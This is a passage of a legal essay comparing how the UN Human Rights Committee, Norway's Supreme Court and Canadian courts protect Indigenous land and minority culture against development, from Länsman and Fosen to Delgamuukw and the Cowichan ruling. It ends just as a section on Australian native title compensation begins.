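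Neither Kenyan case involved a people whose ordinary use of its land was demonstrably destroying it. If one did, the government would have to use the least restrictive measure, which would mean first trying limits on use, such as smaller herds or closed hunting seasons, worked out with the people concerned. It could argue for removal only after these had failed. Even then, UNDRIP bars relocation without FPIC and makes no exception for wildlife.

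## From Lubicon Lake to Fosen: economic development against minority culture

The African Court asked whether Kenya needed to remove the Ogiek to save the Mau Forest. Under Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, by contrast, a government's reasons for a project matter much less than how far a minority could still live in its own way afterwards, so a people can defeat even a project that everyone agrees is useful. In 2021 Norway's Supreme Court relied on Article 27 to invalidate the licences of two of the country's largest wind farms. But the article helps only when a people loses a great deal, and most of those who invoked it in the decades before that ruling failed.

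### Who holds the right

Article 27 forbids states to deny members of ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities the right to enjoy their culture, practise their religion and use their language together with the rest of their group. In *General comment No. 23* (1994), the UN Human Rights Committee describes this as a right "conferred on individuals belonging to minority groups". The right therefore belongs to the individual herder or fisher, although nobody can sustain a herding culture alone, and the Committee often considers harm to the whole group.

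How far Article 27 protects land depends on what counts as culture. In 1988, in the case of Ivan Kitok, a Swedish Sami who had lost his herding rights, the UN Human Rights Committee accepted that the article can cover an economic activity that is essential to an ethnic community's culture. In the general comment, the Committee added that culture can consist of a way of life tied to the use of land, especially for Indigenous peoples, and can include hunting and fishing. It also told states to make sure minorities can take an effective part in decisions that affect them.

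Because Article 27 protects a way of life, claimants do not have to prove that they own the land. This helped Sami herders in Finland, whose pastures are registered as state property. But owning land, or having long used it, is not enough without a culture that depends on it. In 2000 the Committee rejected a claim by the Rehoboth Basters of Namibia, who had lost exclusive use of their communal cattle pastures. Their link to the land went back some 125 years, but the Committee did not think it had given rise to a distinctive culture. Article 27 also gives a people no right to a share of the profits from its land. The Saramaka won such a share under the right to property.

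### Oil in Alberta

The Lubicon Lake Band is a Cree people in northern Alberta. In 1984 its chief, Bernard Ominayak, complained that Canada had allowed the expropriation of about 10,000 square kilometres of the band's territory for commercial purposes, including oil and gas exploration. In an 1899 treaty, Canada had recognised the band's right to continue its traditional way of life. Ominayak said the band was now losing its means of subsistence.

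He based the complaint on self-determination. The UN Human Rights Committee (1990) could not rule on that, because only individuals can use its complaints procedure, so it examined the same facts under Article 27. It found that historical inequities and more recent developments together threatened the band's way of life and culture, in violation of that article. The decision gave little guidance on how serious the harm had to be. It also did little for the band, because the Committee accepted Canada's proposed settlement as an appropriate remedy, although the band had already rejected it. *UN refuses to take sides in Lubicon land-claim dispute* (Morrow, 1990) reported that the Committee blamed both sides for failing to settle. They did not settle until 2018.

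### A quarry and a forest in Finland

The Committee set out its main rule four years later. Finland had let a company quarry a rare building stone on Mount Riutusvaara, a sacred place in the old Sami religion. Ilmari Länsman and forty-seven others, who herded reindeer around the mountain, feared that quarrying and lorries would disturb the animals and the fences used to guide them. Finland replied that national authorities needed some discretion in applying Article 27, as they had under European human rights law. Lawyers call this a margin of appreciation, the freedom an international body leaves a government to judge what its own circumstances require.

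In *Länsman et al. v. Finland* (1994), the UN Human Rights Committee accepted that a state may want to encourage development, but held that the limits on its freedom to do so are set by its obligations under Article 27, not by a margin of appreciation. A measure violates Article 27 if its impact amounts to denying members of a minority the right to enjoy their culture. A measure with "a certain limited impact" on their way of life will not necessarily amount to a denial.

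The value of the stone, which the herders conceded was considerable, therefore made no difference to either side's case. Finland could not have used it to excuse serious harm, nor could the herders have stopped a harmless quarry by showing that Finland had plenty of other stone.

The herders lost because the company had taken only about 30 cubic metres of rock. It had fenced off roughly one hectare, while the herders used 2,586 square kilometres. The authorities had consulted them and restricted quarrying mainly to months when the reindeer were elsewhere. But the Committee held that herders who use modern technology can still rely on Article 27, rejecting an argument that could have defeated many later claims. It also warned Finland that a large expansion of mining in the area might violate the article.

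The herders' next complaint, about logging, was harder to dismiss. The state planned to log within some 3,000 hectares of old forest, about six per cent of their association's winter grazing land. According to the herders, about 40 per cent of the association's reindeer fed there in winter, partly on lichen hanging from old trees, which keeps them alive when ice stops them from reaching food on the ground. A Finnish appeal court thought the harm much worse than the trial court had, but two of its three judges still found no denial of the right.

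In *Jouni E. Länsman et al. v. Finland* (1996), the UN Human Rights Committee agreed with the Finnish courts that the logging would mean extra work and expense but did not appear to threaten the survival of reindeer herding. Finland had argued that a lower threshold would give herders a veto over small and reasonable uses of land, including privately owned land. This is a fair point, since almost any road or timber sale in Lapland affects somebody's reindeer.

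The Committee applied its rule less strictly than it had stated it. It had denied Finland a margin of appreciation in the quarry case, but now noted in the government's favour that officials had weighed the herders' interests against general economic interests. It also relied on the Finnish courts' assessment of the disputed damage. The herders had predicted that some of the effects would take decades to appear, so they could hardly have proved them in 1996. If claimants have to bear that uncertainty, the burden of proof gives a government back some of the discretion that the Committee had refused it.

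### Harm that builds up

A state can damage a culture gradually through projects that are each too small to violate Article 27. The UN Human Rights Committee held in the logging case that activities which are lawful separately may together violate the article. When some of the herders complained about further logging, the Committee said in 2005 that it had to consider past, present and planned felling as a whole. It again found no violation, and attributed the low profits of herding to other causes.

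Considering the combined harm from all projects makes it harder to erode a minority's culture one project at a time, but it treats developers unevenly. Suppose a mine, a road and a dam have each taken some of a herd's winter pasture, and a small logging project would now make herding impossible. The logging may be refused because of damage that others did, while the mine, the road and the dam remain. Companies therefore have an incentive to build early, and herders who wait until they can prove serious cumulative harm may be able to stop only the smallest project.

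### A settlement that some Māori opposed

In a New Zealand case, the Committee had to decide what happens when most of a minority's representatives accept a measure but some members object. During the 1980s, the government tried to protect overfished coastal waters by ending part-time commercial fishing permits. Most part-time commercial fishers were Māori, according to Quimbee's *Apirana Mahuika et al. v. New Zealand*. After litigation over Māori fishing rights, Māori and the government settled in 1992. Māori received fishing quota and the money to buy into Sealord, a large fishing company. In return, they permanently gave up the right to have courts recognise their customary or treaty-based commercial fishing rights, as the High Court of New Zealand recalled in *2025 NZHC 657* (2025).

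Apirana Mahuika and eighteen other Māori complained that the settlement had taken their fisheries without their agreement. In *Communication No. 547/1993* (2000), the UN Human Rights Committee found no violation. New Zealand had consulted widely before legislating, and Māori as a group had gained a large share of the commercial catch. Where members of a minority disagree, the Committee considers whether a restriction serves the interests of all of them and has a reasonable and objective justification for those it harms.

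Since the right belongs to individuals, dissenters can bring complaints that their leaders would never have made. FPIC gives them no such route, because the people's own institutions decide whether to consent. But the group's position still counted heavily against dissenters who brought complaints. Mahuika lost partly because so many other Māori had supported the settlement, and the four herders in the logging case lost partly because their association had not objected to the felling plans.

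### Water for a desert city

In the clearest violation, Peru diverted water from the Andes to supply the city of Tacna, according to the summary of the UN Human Rights Committee's *Poma Poma v. Peru* (2009). Ángela Poma Poma, an Aymara woman, kept alpacas and llamas on highland pasture that depended on that water. The pasture dried out, thousands of animals died, and she had to abandon the land.

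In *Communication No. 1457/2006* (2009), the UN Human Rights Committee asked whether the diversion had a "substantive negative impact" on her enjoyment of her community's cultural life, and found that it did. Peru had neither consulted the community nor required an independent study of the wells' effect on its herds. The Committee held that states may promote economic development, but not at the expense of Article 27 rights. Few public projects are better justified than supplying water to a desert city, so the case is good evidence that the Committee meant what it had said about public benefit in the quarry case.

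The Committee also tightened the rule by requiring the community's FPIC rather than consultation alone. A project must also leave people able to benefit from their traditional economy and must respect proportionality, so as not to endanger the community's survival. Proportionality is a confusing term in a rule that excludes balancing. The Committee seems to have meant it as a further limit on the state, since it tied the word to survival and never weighed Tacna's need for water against the harm to Poma Poma's herd.

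### Turbines on the winter ridges

Six Sami families keep up to 2,100 reindeer on the Fosen peninsula in central Norway. They belong to two siidas, groups that herd together in a particular area. In 2010 the state licensed a wind farm on the winter pasture of each group. The energy ministry upheld the licences in 2013, predicting that herding could continue. The developer received permission to build before the courts had ruled. The Roan wind farm opened in 2019 with 71 turbines, and the Storheia wind farm opened in 2020 with 80.

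The two sites cover about one and a half per cent of the grazing district, but they include land the herds need in the worst part of the year. From January until around Easter, reindeer live on lichen, which they find most easily on high ridges where the wind clears the snow. The turbines stand along those ridges. When rain and frost covered lower pastures with ice, Storheia was the southern group's only secure grazing.

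A Norwegian appeal court found that reindeer would avoid the turbines, so that Storheia and eastern Roan were in practice lost as winter pasture. Other land could not fully replace them, and the herds would have to shrink dramatically. The herders said they could lose up to half their animals, but the court thought this uncertain. One herder had earned just under 300,000 kroner in 2018, so there was little room for a smaller herd. If one family gave up, the other two in its group would lack the people they needed for gathering and slaughter. The appeal court concluded that the wind farms threatened the existence of herding on Fosen, but it let the licences stand because the developer would pay each group about 44.6 million kroner, mostly for feeding reindeer in enclosures during the winter.

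Eleven judges of the Supreme Court of Norway unanimously overturned that decision in *HR-2021-1975-S* (2021). They took their threshold from Poma Poma and asked whether the wind farms, together with other projects, had a substantive negative effect on the herders' ability to enjoy their culture. This threshold did not require the complete end of herding, or losses as severe as those in Peru. The judges also considered that South Sami culture and language are particularly vulnerable and depend on herding. The state had consulted the herders closely and changed some of its plans, but the judges held that this could not make up for harm of this size.

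The developer, Fosen Vind, argued that the court should weigh the harm against the benefits of renewable energy. The judges refused, partly because Article 27 has no clause allowing states to restrict its rights for certain purposes, as the Covenant's articles on matters such as free expression and free movement do, though a state can suspend it in a public emergency. They also reasoned that a minority would have little protection if the majority could limit its rights by citing the majority's own legitimate needs. A democratic government can nearly always identify a need shared by more people than belong to the minority.

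The judges made an exception for cases where Article 27 conflicts with another basic right, in which a court would have to balance the two. The right to a healthy environment might be one such right. But the energy directorate had considered several wind projects in the region in 2009 and chose these sites partly because their planning was further along. As the case stood, Norway could have built wind power elsewhere with less harm to the herders, so it had not shown that the two rights conflicted.

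This part of the judgment is less absolute than the rest. If Storheia had been the only practical site, the court might have had to weigh the herders' culture against protecting the climate. Governments can describe many projects as serving a basic right, and Tacna's water would qualify more easily than Norway's electricity. These judges asked whether the state had another way to meet the need. The exception could become large if courts accepted such descriptions without asking that question.

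The judges also rejected the plan for winter feeding, which involved keeping half a herd in an enclosure for about 90 days every winter. Nobody in Norway had tried this, and it departed considerably from nomadic herding. Compensation can sometimes keep the harm below the threshold, for example by paying for fences or electronic tags that help herders continue their work. But the court would not assume that a payment could preserve a culture while replacing the practice it depends on.

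### The settlements

The court had declared the licences invalid but had not ordered the turbines removed. The case had reached it as a dispute over compensation for expropriation. A government ministry had to decide what to do next, and the wind farms kept running. In early 2023 young Sami activists blocked ministries in Oslo, and in March the government apologised to the herders.

The southern group settled in December 2023. Fosen Vind agreed to pay a significant sum towards herding, according to the Norwegian government's *Agreement between Sør-Fosen Sijte and Fosen Vind*, and the state promised to help find more winter pasture. Storheia will keep operating under its current licence, but the company cannot renew or extend it without the herders' consent, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*. The northern group was then still demanding the removal of more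 than 40 turbines. It settled in March 2024, the Norwegian Ministry of Energy announced in *Agreement between Nord-Fosen siida and Roan Vind* (2024). The Norwegian National Human Rights Institution's *Agreement Reached with Reindeer Owners in Fosen (updated)* describes similar terms, including compensation, extra land and a veto over operation beyond the licence period. The ministry judged that the agreements had ended the violation and stopped considering whether to reverse the licences.

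The herders can therefore refuse to let the wind farms continue, but only after the farms have run for a full licence period. They negotiated while the turbines were running, after the government had left them in place for more than two years, so it is hard to say how freely they chose. Still, the judgment improved their position considerably. The first court to value their losses had awarded the two groups less than 20 million kroner between them, with no veto and no replacement land.

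Whether the agreements protect herding depends on the replacement land. Aneo, whose subsidiary owns Roan, gave winter 2026/27 as the target for the northern group to start using it. Until the herders have pasture they can use in an icy winter, the agreements pay them for their loss but don't remove the threat to herding on which the court based its ruling.

### A threshold or a balance

Most of the courts in the earlier cases used proportionality, so a government that loses can hope to win next time with a more valuable project. Under Article 27, a larger gain does not justify the harm once the harm is serious enough. This is a major advantage for a people whose opponents are numerous, wealthy or highly productive.

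The threshold rule protects much less when the harm is smaller. Under Yakye Axa, any restriction of communal property needs an imperative public interest. Article 27 requires no comparable justification for a measure with limited impact, so a state may disturb a sacred mountain to quarry ornamental stone as freely as to build a hospital. The herders bear the extra work and costs, and any compensation depends on national law.

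A high threshold also makes it hard for complainants to win. Carnegie Council's *The UN Human Rights Committee's Decisions* (2005) found that the Committee had rejected nearly all minority complaints or declared them inadmissible. The Committee's record has improved since then. Besides Poma Poma's case, it found violations of Article 27 in 2021, over pesticides that drifted from commercial farms onto an Indigenous community in Paraguay, and in 2022, over Australia's failure to protect Torres Strait Islanders adequately from climate change. But judges who are not allowed to weigh a project's benefits still know what those benefits are, and may be slower to find serious harm when doing so would stop an important project. A balancing test at least requires them to explain how much the benefits influenced their decision.

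The threshold also gives little guidance on how to divide the land a people could lose and still carry on. A state could take pasture bit by bit until herding was barely viable, and only then would Article 27 stop it. The people would keep their culture but have no spare pasture for a bad winter or a growing population. In principle, the Saramaka rule avoids this by combining the two approaches, which gives some protection to land a people could survive without, provided that judges apply the necessity test.

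## Canada: when a government may override Aboriginal title

Canada's Supreme Court lets governments weigh public benefits against a people's land rights, even though the constitution protects those rights. Norway's Supreme Court, by contrast, refused to weigh the benefits of wind power against serious harm to Sami herding. Aboriginal title is a group's right to exclusive use and control of land it occupied when the Crown asserted sovereignty. In 1997 the Canadian court listed farming, mining, dams and the settlement of newcomers among the aims that could justify overriding that title. This reasoning closely resembles the productive-use argument, but a government that relies on one of these aims must also meet other conditions, including one that protects future generations.

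### A net that was too long

Section 35 of the Constitution Act 1982 recognises and affirms the existing rights of Canada's Aboriginal peoples, including their treaty rights. Section 35 is not part of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, so the Charter's clause permitting reasonable limits does not apply to it. It also has no limits clause of its own, so the courts had to decide whether governments could restrict these rights at all.

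In 1984 Ronald Sparrow, a Musqueam man from Vancouver, was charged with fishing for salmon with a drift net longer than his band's licence allowed. In *R. v. Sparrow* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a century of regulation had not extinguished the Musqueam right to fish for food. It also held that section 35 rights are not absolute, and set out a test for justified infringement, meaning a limit on a right that a court upholds because the government has met certain conditions.

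The claimant must first show that the government has interfered with the right. According to a case summary by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), a court asks whether the limit is unreasonable, whether it causes undue hardship, and whether it denies the holders their preferred way of exercising the right. The burden then shifts to the Crown, meaning the federal or provincial government. It must show that it has a valid objective and that its conduct is consistent with its fiduciary duty to the group, which is similar to a trustee's duty to a beneficiary. RAVEN, a charity that funds Indigenous litigation, says in its account of *R v. Sparrow* that the Crown can meet this duty by infringing as little as possible, paying fair compensation for expropriation and consulting the group.

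The Court treated conservation as a clearly valid objective and rejected "the public interest" as too vague. Once the government had provided for conservation, Aboriginal people fishing for food came ahead of commercial and sport fishers. The Musqueam could therefore take the salmon they needed before a cannery could, even if the cannery would earn more from the fish.

### Gladstone and the claims of other users

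The ranking in Sparrow worked because people need a limited amount of fish for food. In R. v. Gladstone (1996), two Heiltsuk men had tried to sell herring spawn on kelp without the required licence, and the Court found that their nation had traded it commercially before Europeans came. A right to sell has no such limit, so Chief Justice Antonio Lamer reasoned that strict priority could give the Heiltsuk the entire catch. He therefore required the government only to show that it had taken their right into account and given it real weight.

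Lamer also widened the list of valid objectives to include regional and economic fairness, and recognition that non-Aboriginal people had long relied on the fishery. He argued that limits on Aboriginal rights serving aims "of sufficient importance to the broader community as a whole" were part of reconciling Aboriginal peoples with the society around them.

Justice Beverley McLachlin objected in her dissent in R. v. Van der Peet, another fishing case decided the same day. She would have allowed limits that any responsible user must accept, such as those needed to conserve the stock or prevent harm to others. In her view, the majority went further and let governments cut down a constitutional right to satisfy the economic demands of non-Aboriginal people. She thought reconciliation should come through treaties, because an Aboriginal people has to agree to a treaty.

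She identified a gap in Lamer's reasoning. The danger that one group would take all the fish justified a flexible rule of priority, but it did not require the Court to accept other users' economic interests as a reason for limiting the right.

### Paragraph 165

The Supreme Court of Canada applied the wider approach to land in *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997). Hereditary chiefs of the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en had claimed 58,000 square kilometres of British Columbia. The trial judge had given their oral histories no independent weight, and the Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It also defined Aboriginal title for the first time.

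Aboriginal title covers the land itself, including its minerals, and its holders may use the land in ways their ancestors did not. The Saramaka failed to win ownership of their gold because they had no tradition of using it, but the Canadian rule requires no such tradition.

In paragraph 165, Lamer then named aims that could justify infringing that title, including the development of agriculture, forestry, mining and hydroelectric power, the general economic development of British Columbia's interior, environmental protection, and infrastructure. He added "the settlement of foreign populations to support those aims". "Foreign" here means foreign to the title-holders, so the phrase describes what colonial governments had been doing in British Columbia since the 1850s.

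Every judge accepted economic development and settlement as valid objectives in principle, including McLachlin, who had objected to the wider approach the year before. The Court was not ruling on a particular infringement, so it did not need the list to decide the appeal. Lamer left courts to examine case by case whether a government measure served one of the listed aims.

The list excludes very little. Sparrow had rejected the public interest as too broad, but the general economic development of a region is hardly narrower. The protection therefore depends on the second half of the test, the Crown's fiduciary duty. Lamer held that the Crown must always consult title-holders, usually more than minimally, and that it will ordinarily owe them fair compensation. He said some cases might require their full consent.

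Delgamuukw also contains an odd imbalance. Title-holders may not use their land in ways irreconcilable with their attachment to it. Lamer gave the example of a group that had occupied land as a hunting ground and could not strip-mine it without first surrendering its title to the Crown. Yet mining is one of the aims that can justify the Crown in overriding that title.

### Reconciliation or the old argument

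Critics see the arguments of Locke and Vattel in this list, because it treats farming and settlement as reasons to override the inhabitants' rights. Borrows (1999) argued in *Sovereignty's Alchemy* that Delgamuukw somewhat improved the protection of Aboriginal title but kept a legal framework that undermines Aboriginal land rights. He criticised the judges for accepting the Crown's sovereignty without examining it. If the source of the Crown's authority over the Gitksan is in doubt, so is its power to decide which of their lands the province needs.

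Lamer based his answer on the purpose of section 35, which he took to be reconciling the earlier presence of Aboriginal peoples with the sovereignty of the Crown. Aboriginal societies now exist within a larger community, whose other members also have homes and livelihoods there. "Let us face it, we are all here to stay," he wrote at the end of his judgment. Without a power to override title, a single group could block a road or power line that many other people depended on.

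His defenders can add that ordinary landowners have less protection than Aboriginal title holders. Canada's constitution contains no general right to property, so a province can expropriate a farmer's field under an ordinary statute without proving a compelling objective to a judge. Paragraph 165 also differs from Locke's argument because it starts from the premise that the land has an owner, whom the state will ordinarily have to pay.

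The comparison with the farmer is correct in law, but it leaves out politics. Most voters would resist a government that regularly took farms and gave them to more efficient farmers. The Gitksan could not rely on this, because most voters were not Gitksan and many lived on land that settlers had obtained in this way. Section 35 was supposed to protect peoples whom ordinary politics had not protected.

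Both sides can agree that some public needs should prevail over title, but they disagree about whether those needs include the gains of other private users. Paragraph 165 does not distinguish between, for example, a flood barrier and a profitable cattle ranch. Both contribute to regional development, but only the flood barrier resembles the public works for which governments usually expropriate land.

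### Proving title in Tsilhqot'in

No court had yet declared Aboriginal title to a particular piece of land when the Tsilhqot'in case reached the Supreme Court. The Tsilhqot'in, a semi-nomadic people of central British Columbia, had sued after the province licensed a company to log in their territory. The province's appeal court would have recognised title only at sites of intensive use, such as villages and fishing rocks, according to the Asper Centre's *Tsilhqot’in Nation v British Columbia*.

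In *Tsilhqot’in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected that approach and declared title to more than 1,700 square kilometres. McLachlin, by then Chief Justice, wrote for a unanimous court. To prove title there, a group must show that it occupied the land sufficiently and exclusively in 1846, when Britain asserted sovereignty. If it relies on present occupation as evidence, it must also show continuity between present and past occupation.

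Whether occupation is sufficient depends on the people and the land. Regular hunting, fishing and trapping can be enough if the group also acted in ways that would have shown outsiders that it held the land. The Tsilhqot'in had repelled other peoples and required visitors to ask permission. They numbered only about 400, but the Court took into account that the rugged land could support at most a thousand people. Vattel, by contrast, had treated a sparse population as a reason to let newcomers in.

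The test remains difficult to apply. The Nuchatlaht, a nation of fewer than 200 people when they sued in 2017, claimed 201 square kilometres of Nootka Island. Their evidence included 8,386 trees from which people had stripped bark or cut wood. The trial judge thought their culture was oriented towards the sea and awarded them less than 12 square kilometres, mostly along the coast. In April 2026 British Columbia's Court of Appeal granted the whole claim, finding that the Nuchatlaht had needed to travel often into the higher forest. According to Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Nuchatlaht title case heads to Supreme Court of Canada* (2026), the Supreme Court agreed in October to hear the province's appeal, and a decision is likely in the second half of 2027.

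### The limit for future generations

In Tsilhqot'in, the Court held that title gives a group the right to decide how the land is used, to manage it and to receive its economic benefits. Anyone else who wants to use the land must seek the group's consent. If the group refuses, the government can proceed only by justifying the infringement of its title.

To justify an override, the government must first have consulted the group and accommodated its interests. It also needs a compelling and substantial objective, which the court must consider from the group's perspective as well as the public's. Finally, the measure must be proportionate. It must be necessary to achieve the objective and go no further than that requires, and the harm to the group must not outweigh the expected benefits.

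British Columbia failed to show an objective that justified the logging. It had argued that the logging would bring economic benefits and stop an infestation of mountain pine beetles. The trial judge had found that logging the proposed sites would not pay and was not aimed at the beetles, and the Supreme Court saw no reason to disagree. McLachlin quoted with approval the list of objectives from Delgamuukw, which includes forestry, but the province still had to produce evidence about the specific sites it wanted to log.

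The Court also held that the Crown cannot justify an incursion, however great the public benefit, if it would substantially deprive future generations of the benefit of the land, because title belongs to them as well as to the present generation. The same limit applies to the title-holders. This removes much of the imbalance in Delgamuukw, because a government may no longer impose damage that the owners themselves would be forbidden to cause.

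The limit is similar to the threshold that the UN Human Rights Committee and Norway's Supreme Court applied to minority culture, but it protects a group's land rather than its way of life. It could matter most for dams. Hydroelectric power is on the list in paragraph 165, but a reservoir that flooded most of a nation's territory would probably deprive later generations of the land's benefit, however much electricity the dam produced.

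It is unclear how much damage the limit allows. McLachlin wrote that some permanent changes may be possible and left later courts to judge particular uses. Suppose a mine ruined one valley but paid for a fund that supported the nation for centuries. The descendants would be richer, but the money might not count as a benefit "of the land". If it does count, the limit protects their wealth but not necessarily their territory. Otherwise, the limit may also stop a nation from choosing such a mine for itself, unless it surrenders the land.

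### When title is claimed but not proved

Most Aboriginal title claims have not reached judgment. The Tsilhqot'in litigation took about 25 years, long enough for a province to license a great deal of logging on claimed land. The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in Haida Nation v. British Columbia (2004). The province had let the timber company Weyerhaeuser take over a licence to log old forest on Haida Gwaii, an archipelago the Haida had claimed for more than a hundred years.

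The Court held that the Crown must consult a group as soon as it knows, or should know, of a possible claim and is considering something that might harm it. The duty grows with the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the harm. Notice and discussion may be enough when the claim is weak and the harm minor, but a group with a strong claim that faces lasting harm may be entitled to make submissions, take part formally in the decision and receive written reasons. The Crown may also have to change its plans.

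The Crown's duty to consult does not give claimants a veto before they prove their title. The forestry company Weyerhaeuser owed the Haida no duty to consult. The Crown may delegate procedural parts of consultation to a company, but it remains legally responsible. In Sarayaku, by contrast, the Inter-American Court refused to let Ecuador delegate the duty at all.

A government can approve a mine on land under an Aboriginal title claim with much less justification than it would need after a court declared title. The Tsilhqot'in judgment gives it less reason to approve projects before a court rules, because the Crown may have to cancel a project it approved without consent if a court later recognises title. That risk gives companies a reason to seek consent early, but cancelling a mine cannot restore land the company has already dug up.

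Courts enforce the duty to consult. In June 2026 a court in British Columbia ruled that the province had not properly consulted a First Nation before making a determination about a large undeveloped gold mine in the northwest. The nation said the determination had "effectively greenlit" the project (Chiang, 2026, *B.C. court finds province didn’t properly consult First Nation*). Inadequate consultation is much quicker to prove than title, but the usual remedy is more consultation, after which the government may approve the project again.

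### Land that other people own

The Cowichan, whose main communities are on Vancouver Island, claimed the site of an old village on the Fraser River, in what is now the Vancouver suburb of Richmond. The Crown had long ago granted much of the land to settlers, so this claim, unlike those of the Tsilhqot'in and Nuchatlaht, covered private land. The trial lasted 513 days, according to Paul Seaman of the law firm Gowling WLG. The neighbouring Musqueam and Tsawwassen opposed the claim.

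In August 2025 Justice Barbara Young declared that the Cowichan held Aboriginal title to part of the area, including privately owned lots. She held that the Crown's grants of private title had unjustifiably infringed that Aboriginal title. The law firm Cassels (2025) reports that she treated Aboriginal title as senior to private ownership and refused to let British Columbia's land registration statute protect the private titles. Richmond was in fact settled, so the ruling suggests that including settlement on the Delgamuukw list is not enough to justify what the Crown did to bring it about.

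The private owners kept their titles because the Cowichan had not asked the court to cancel them. But Young declared certain titles held by governments "defective and invalid" and required the Crown to negotiate with the Cowichan. According to the law firm BLG (2025), the Crown had 18 months to work out arrangements for transferring or sharing land.

The owners still have trouble selling. Carpay, in *BC should repeal DRIPA and protect homeowners’ property titles*, counts about 150 private lots in the area and says that none had sold in the fifteen months after the ruling. He heads a legal advocacy group and strongly opposes the decision, but his claim is plausible because buyers have an obvious reason to wait for the appeal. Montrose Properties, the area's largest landowner, asked to reopen the trial, arguing that the court had unfairly left it out. paNOW's *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen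 landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case* (2026) reports that a judge rejected the request in June 2026 as an abuse of process.

In December 2025, New Brunswick's Court of Appeal took the opposite view of private land in a case that the Wolastoqey Nation brought against timber companies and others. It refused to declare Aboriginal title over private land because it thought two exclusive rights could not coexist there. The court also warned that doing so would be a "death knell" for efforts to reconcile Aboriginal title with other Canadians' interests, according to Mondaq's *Aboriginal title over private lands*. Carpay notes that the court left open a claim for compensation from the Crown.

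The New Brunswick rule protects people who bought land in good faith and makes the Crown pay for its own mistakes. But under this rule, the Crown could also sell land and so prevent a court from declaring Aboriginal title to it. The Inter-American Court rejected a similar result in Sawhoyamaxa, holding that private ownership alone was not enough reason to refuse restitution.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the Wolastoqey appeal in May 2026. British Columbia's attorney general at the time said this helped the province's appeal against the Cowichan ruling, according to CFJC Today's *Ruling against Aboriginal title on private land is allowed to stand* (2026). The help is limited, because declining to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's decision, and a New Brunswick ruling does not bind courts in British Columbia. Carpay says the main arguments in the Cowichan appeal are due in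 November 2027.

### Bringing UNDRIP into Canadian law

British Columbia's 2019 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act requires the government, working with Indigenous peoples, to take all measures necessary to make the province's laws consistent with UNDRIP. The federal act of 2021 imposes a similar duty for federal laws. In 2021 the province also told courts to interpret its statutes consistently with UNDRIP. These changes give claimants another way to challenge a law, but they leave the justification test under section 35 in place.

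The Gitxaała Nation and the Ehattesaht First Nation relied on the provincial act to challenge British Columbia's system for staking mineral claims. Prospectors could register a claim online without anyone first consulting the people whose territory it covered. In 2023 a judge held that this breached the Crown's duty to consult but refused to decide whether the system was consistent with UNDRIP, because he did not think the act gave courts that task.

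The province's Court of Appeal disagreed in December 2025, by two judges to one. According to Young Anderson's *British Columbia Court of Appeal finds UNDRIP Applicable to Law in BC* (2025), the majority held that the act brings UNDRIP into provincial law as an aid to interpretation. Fasken's *UNDRIP in Action* (2025) reports that the majority also declared the mineral system inconsistent with Article 32(2). Because the system provided for no prior consultation, it failed that article's duty to consult, and the judges did not have to decide whether FPIC includes a right to refuse.

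Critics of the ruling worry that judges will now test every provincial statute against a broadly worded declaration. The law professor Nigel Bankes was less alarmed, subtitling his paper *Gitxaala and the Conundrum of UNDRIP Implementing Legislation* "The Sky Has Not Fallen In". The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear the province's appeal, according to Bennett Jones' *Supreme Court to Hear Landmark Case Involving Mineral Rights and Licensing Regimes* (2026).

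British Columbia's politicians may act before the judges do. *B.C.'s DRIPA drama, explained* (Waters, 2026) describes the outrage that Premier David Eby's attempts to change the act had provoked by May 2026. The Conservatives won the provincial election in October after promising to repeal it. Rebel News, which opposes the act, reports in *Doerkson orders DRIPA repeal in new attorney general's mandate* that on 24 November the new premier, Lorne Doerkson, told his attorney general to repeal both the act and the interpretation rule. The instruction set no date, and repeal needs a vote of the legislature.

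Indigenous leaders disagree about what repeal would do. The president of the Union of B.C. Indian Chiefs called the plan "a declaration of war". Chris Sankey, an Indigenous businessman and former Conservative candidate, argues that the act slowed partnerships and that companies will still need First Nations' consent without it, according to Head Topics' *B.C. Indigenous Leader Endorsed Repeal of DRIPA Law Amid Economic Growth Debate*. He may be right about companies that want to avoid litigation, but that motive protects First Nations less than a statute does.

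The Supreme Court is due to hear the Gitxaała appeal on 19 and 20 January 2027. If the legislature repeals the provincial act before the judges rule, their interpretation may matter mainly as a guide to the federal act. Repeal would not remove Aboriginal title or the Crown's duty to consult, because section 35 of the constitution protects both and a province cannot amend it alone.

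## Yindjibarndi v. Western Australia: the price of land taken for mining

In Delgamuukw, Canada's Supreme Court held that a government that overrides Aboriginal title will ordinarily owe fair compensation, but left the amount open. In 2026 an Australian court had to put a dollar figure on the damage a group of iron ore mines had done to native title land. If a state can let a company use a people's land without their agreement as long as somebody pays, their protection depends heavily on how much must be paid.

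Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew the standard distinction between property rules and liability rules in a 1972 Harvard Law Review article. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a thing must buy it at a price its owner accepts, and the owner may refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, someone may take or damage the thing without the owner's agreement if they pay a sum set by a court or other public body. Compulsory purchase is the most familiar example of a liability rule.

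Calabresi and Melamed saw a good reason for liability rules, which let land be taken at a price set by officials: they keep owners from blocking a worthwhile project. If a town wants to turn a thousand small plots into a park, each owner may hold out for more money, and without such a rule the park may never be built, even if it is worth more than all the plots. But officials can't easily tell what a plot is worth to its owner, so they tend to pay market value, which is too little for owners who value their land at more than that.

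### The right to negotiate

After the Mabo decision, Australia's parliament passed the Native Title Act 1993. Before a state grants a mining lease on native title land, the state and the company must normally negotiate in good faith with the native title holders, or with people who have a registered claim. If they have not agreed within six months of the state's notice, any party can ask the National Native Title Tribunal to decide. The Tribunal can forbid the grant or allow it, with or without conditions. It has very rarely forbidden one, and the Act does not let it order a company to pay the holders a share of profits, income or output.

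The right to negotiate therefore lies between a property rule and a liability rule. Native title holders can bargain as an owner would, and many in the Pilbara, the iron ore region of Western Australia, have obtained royalties. But they cannot refuse permanently, and if talks fail they may receive only the compensation a court awards. A company's offer will reflect the cost of delay and what it expects to pay without an agreement, so a low award in one case can reduce what companies offer other groups.

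### Mines without an agreement

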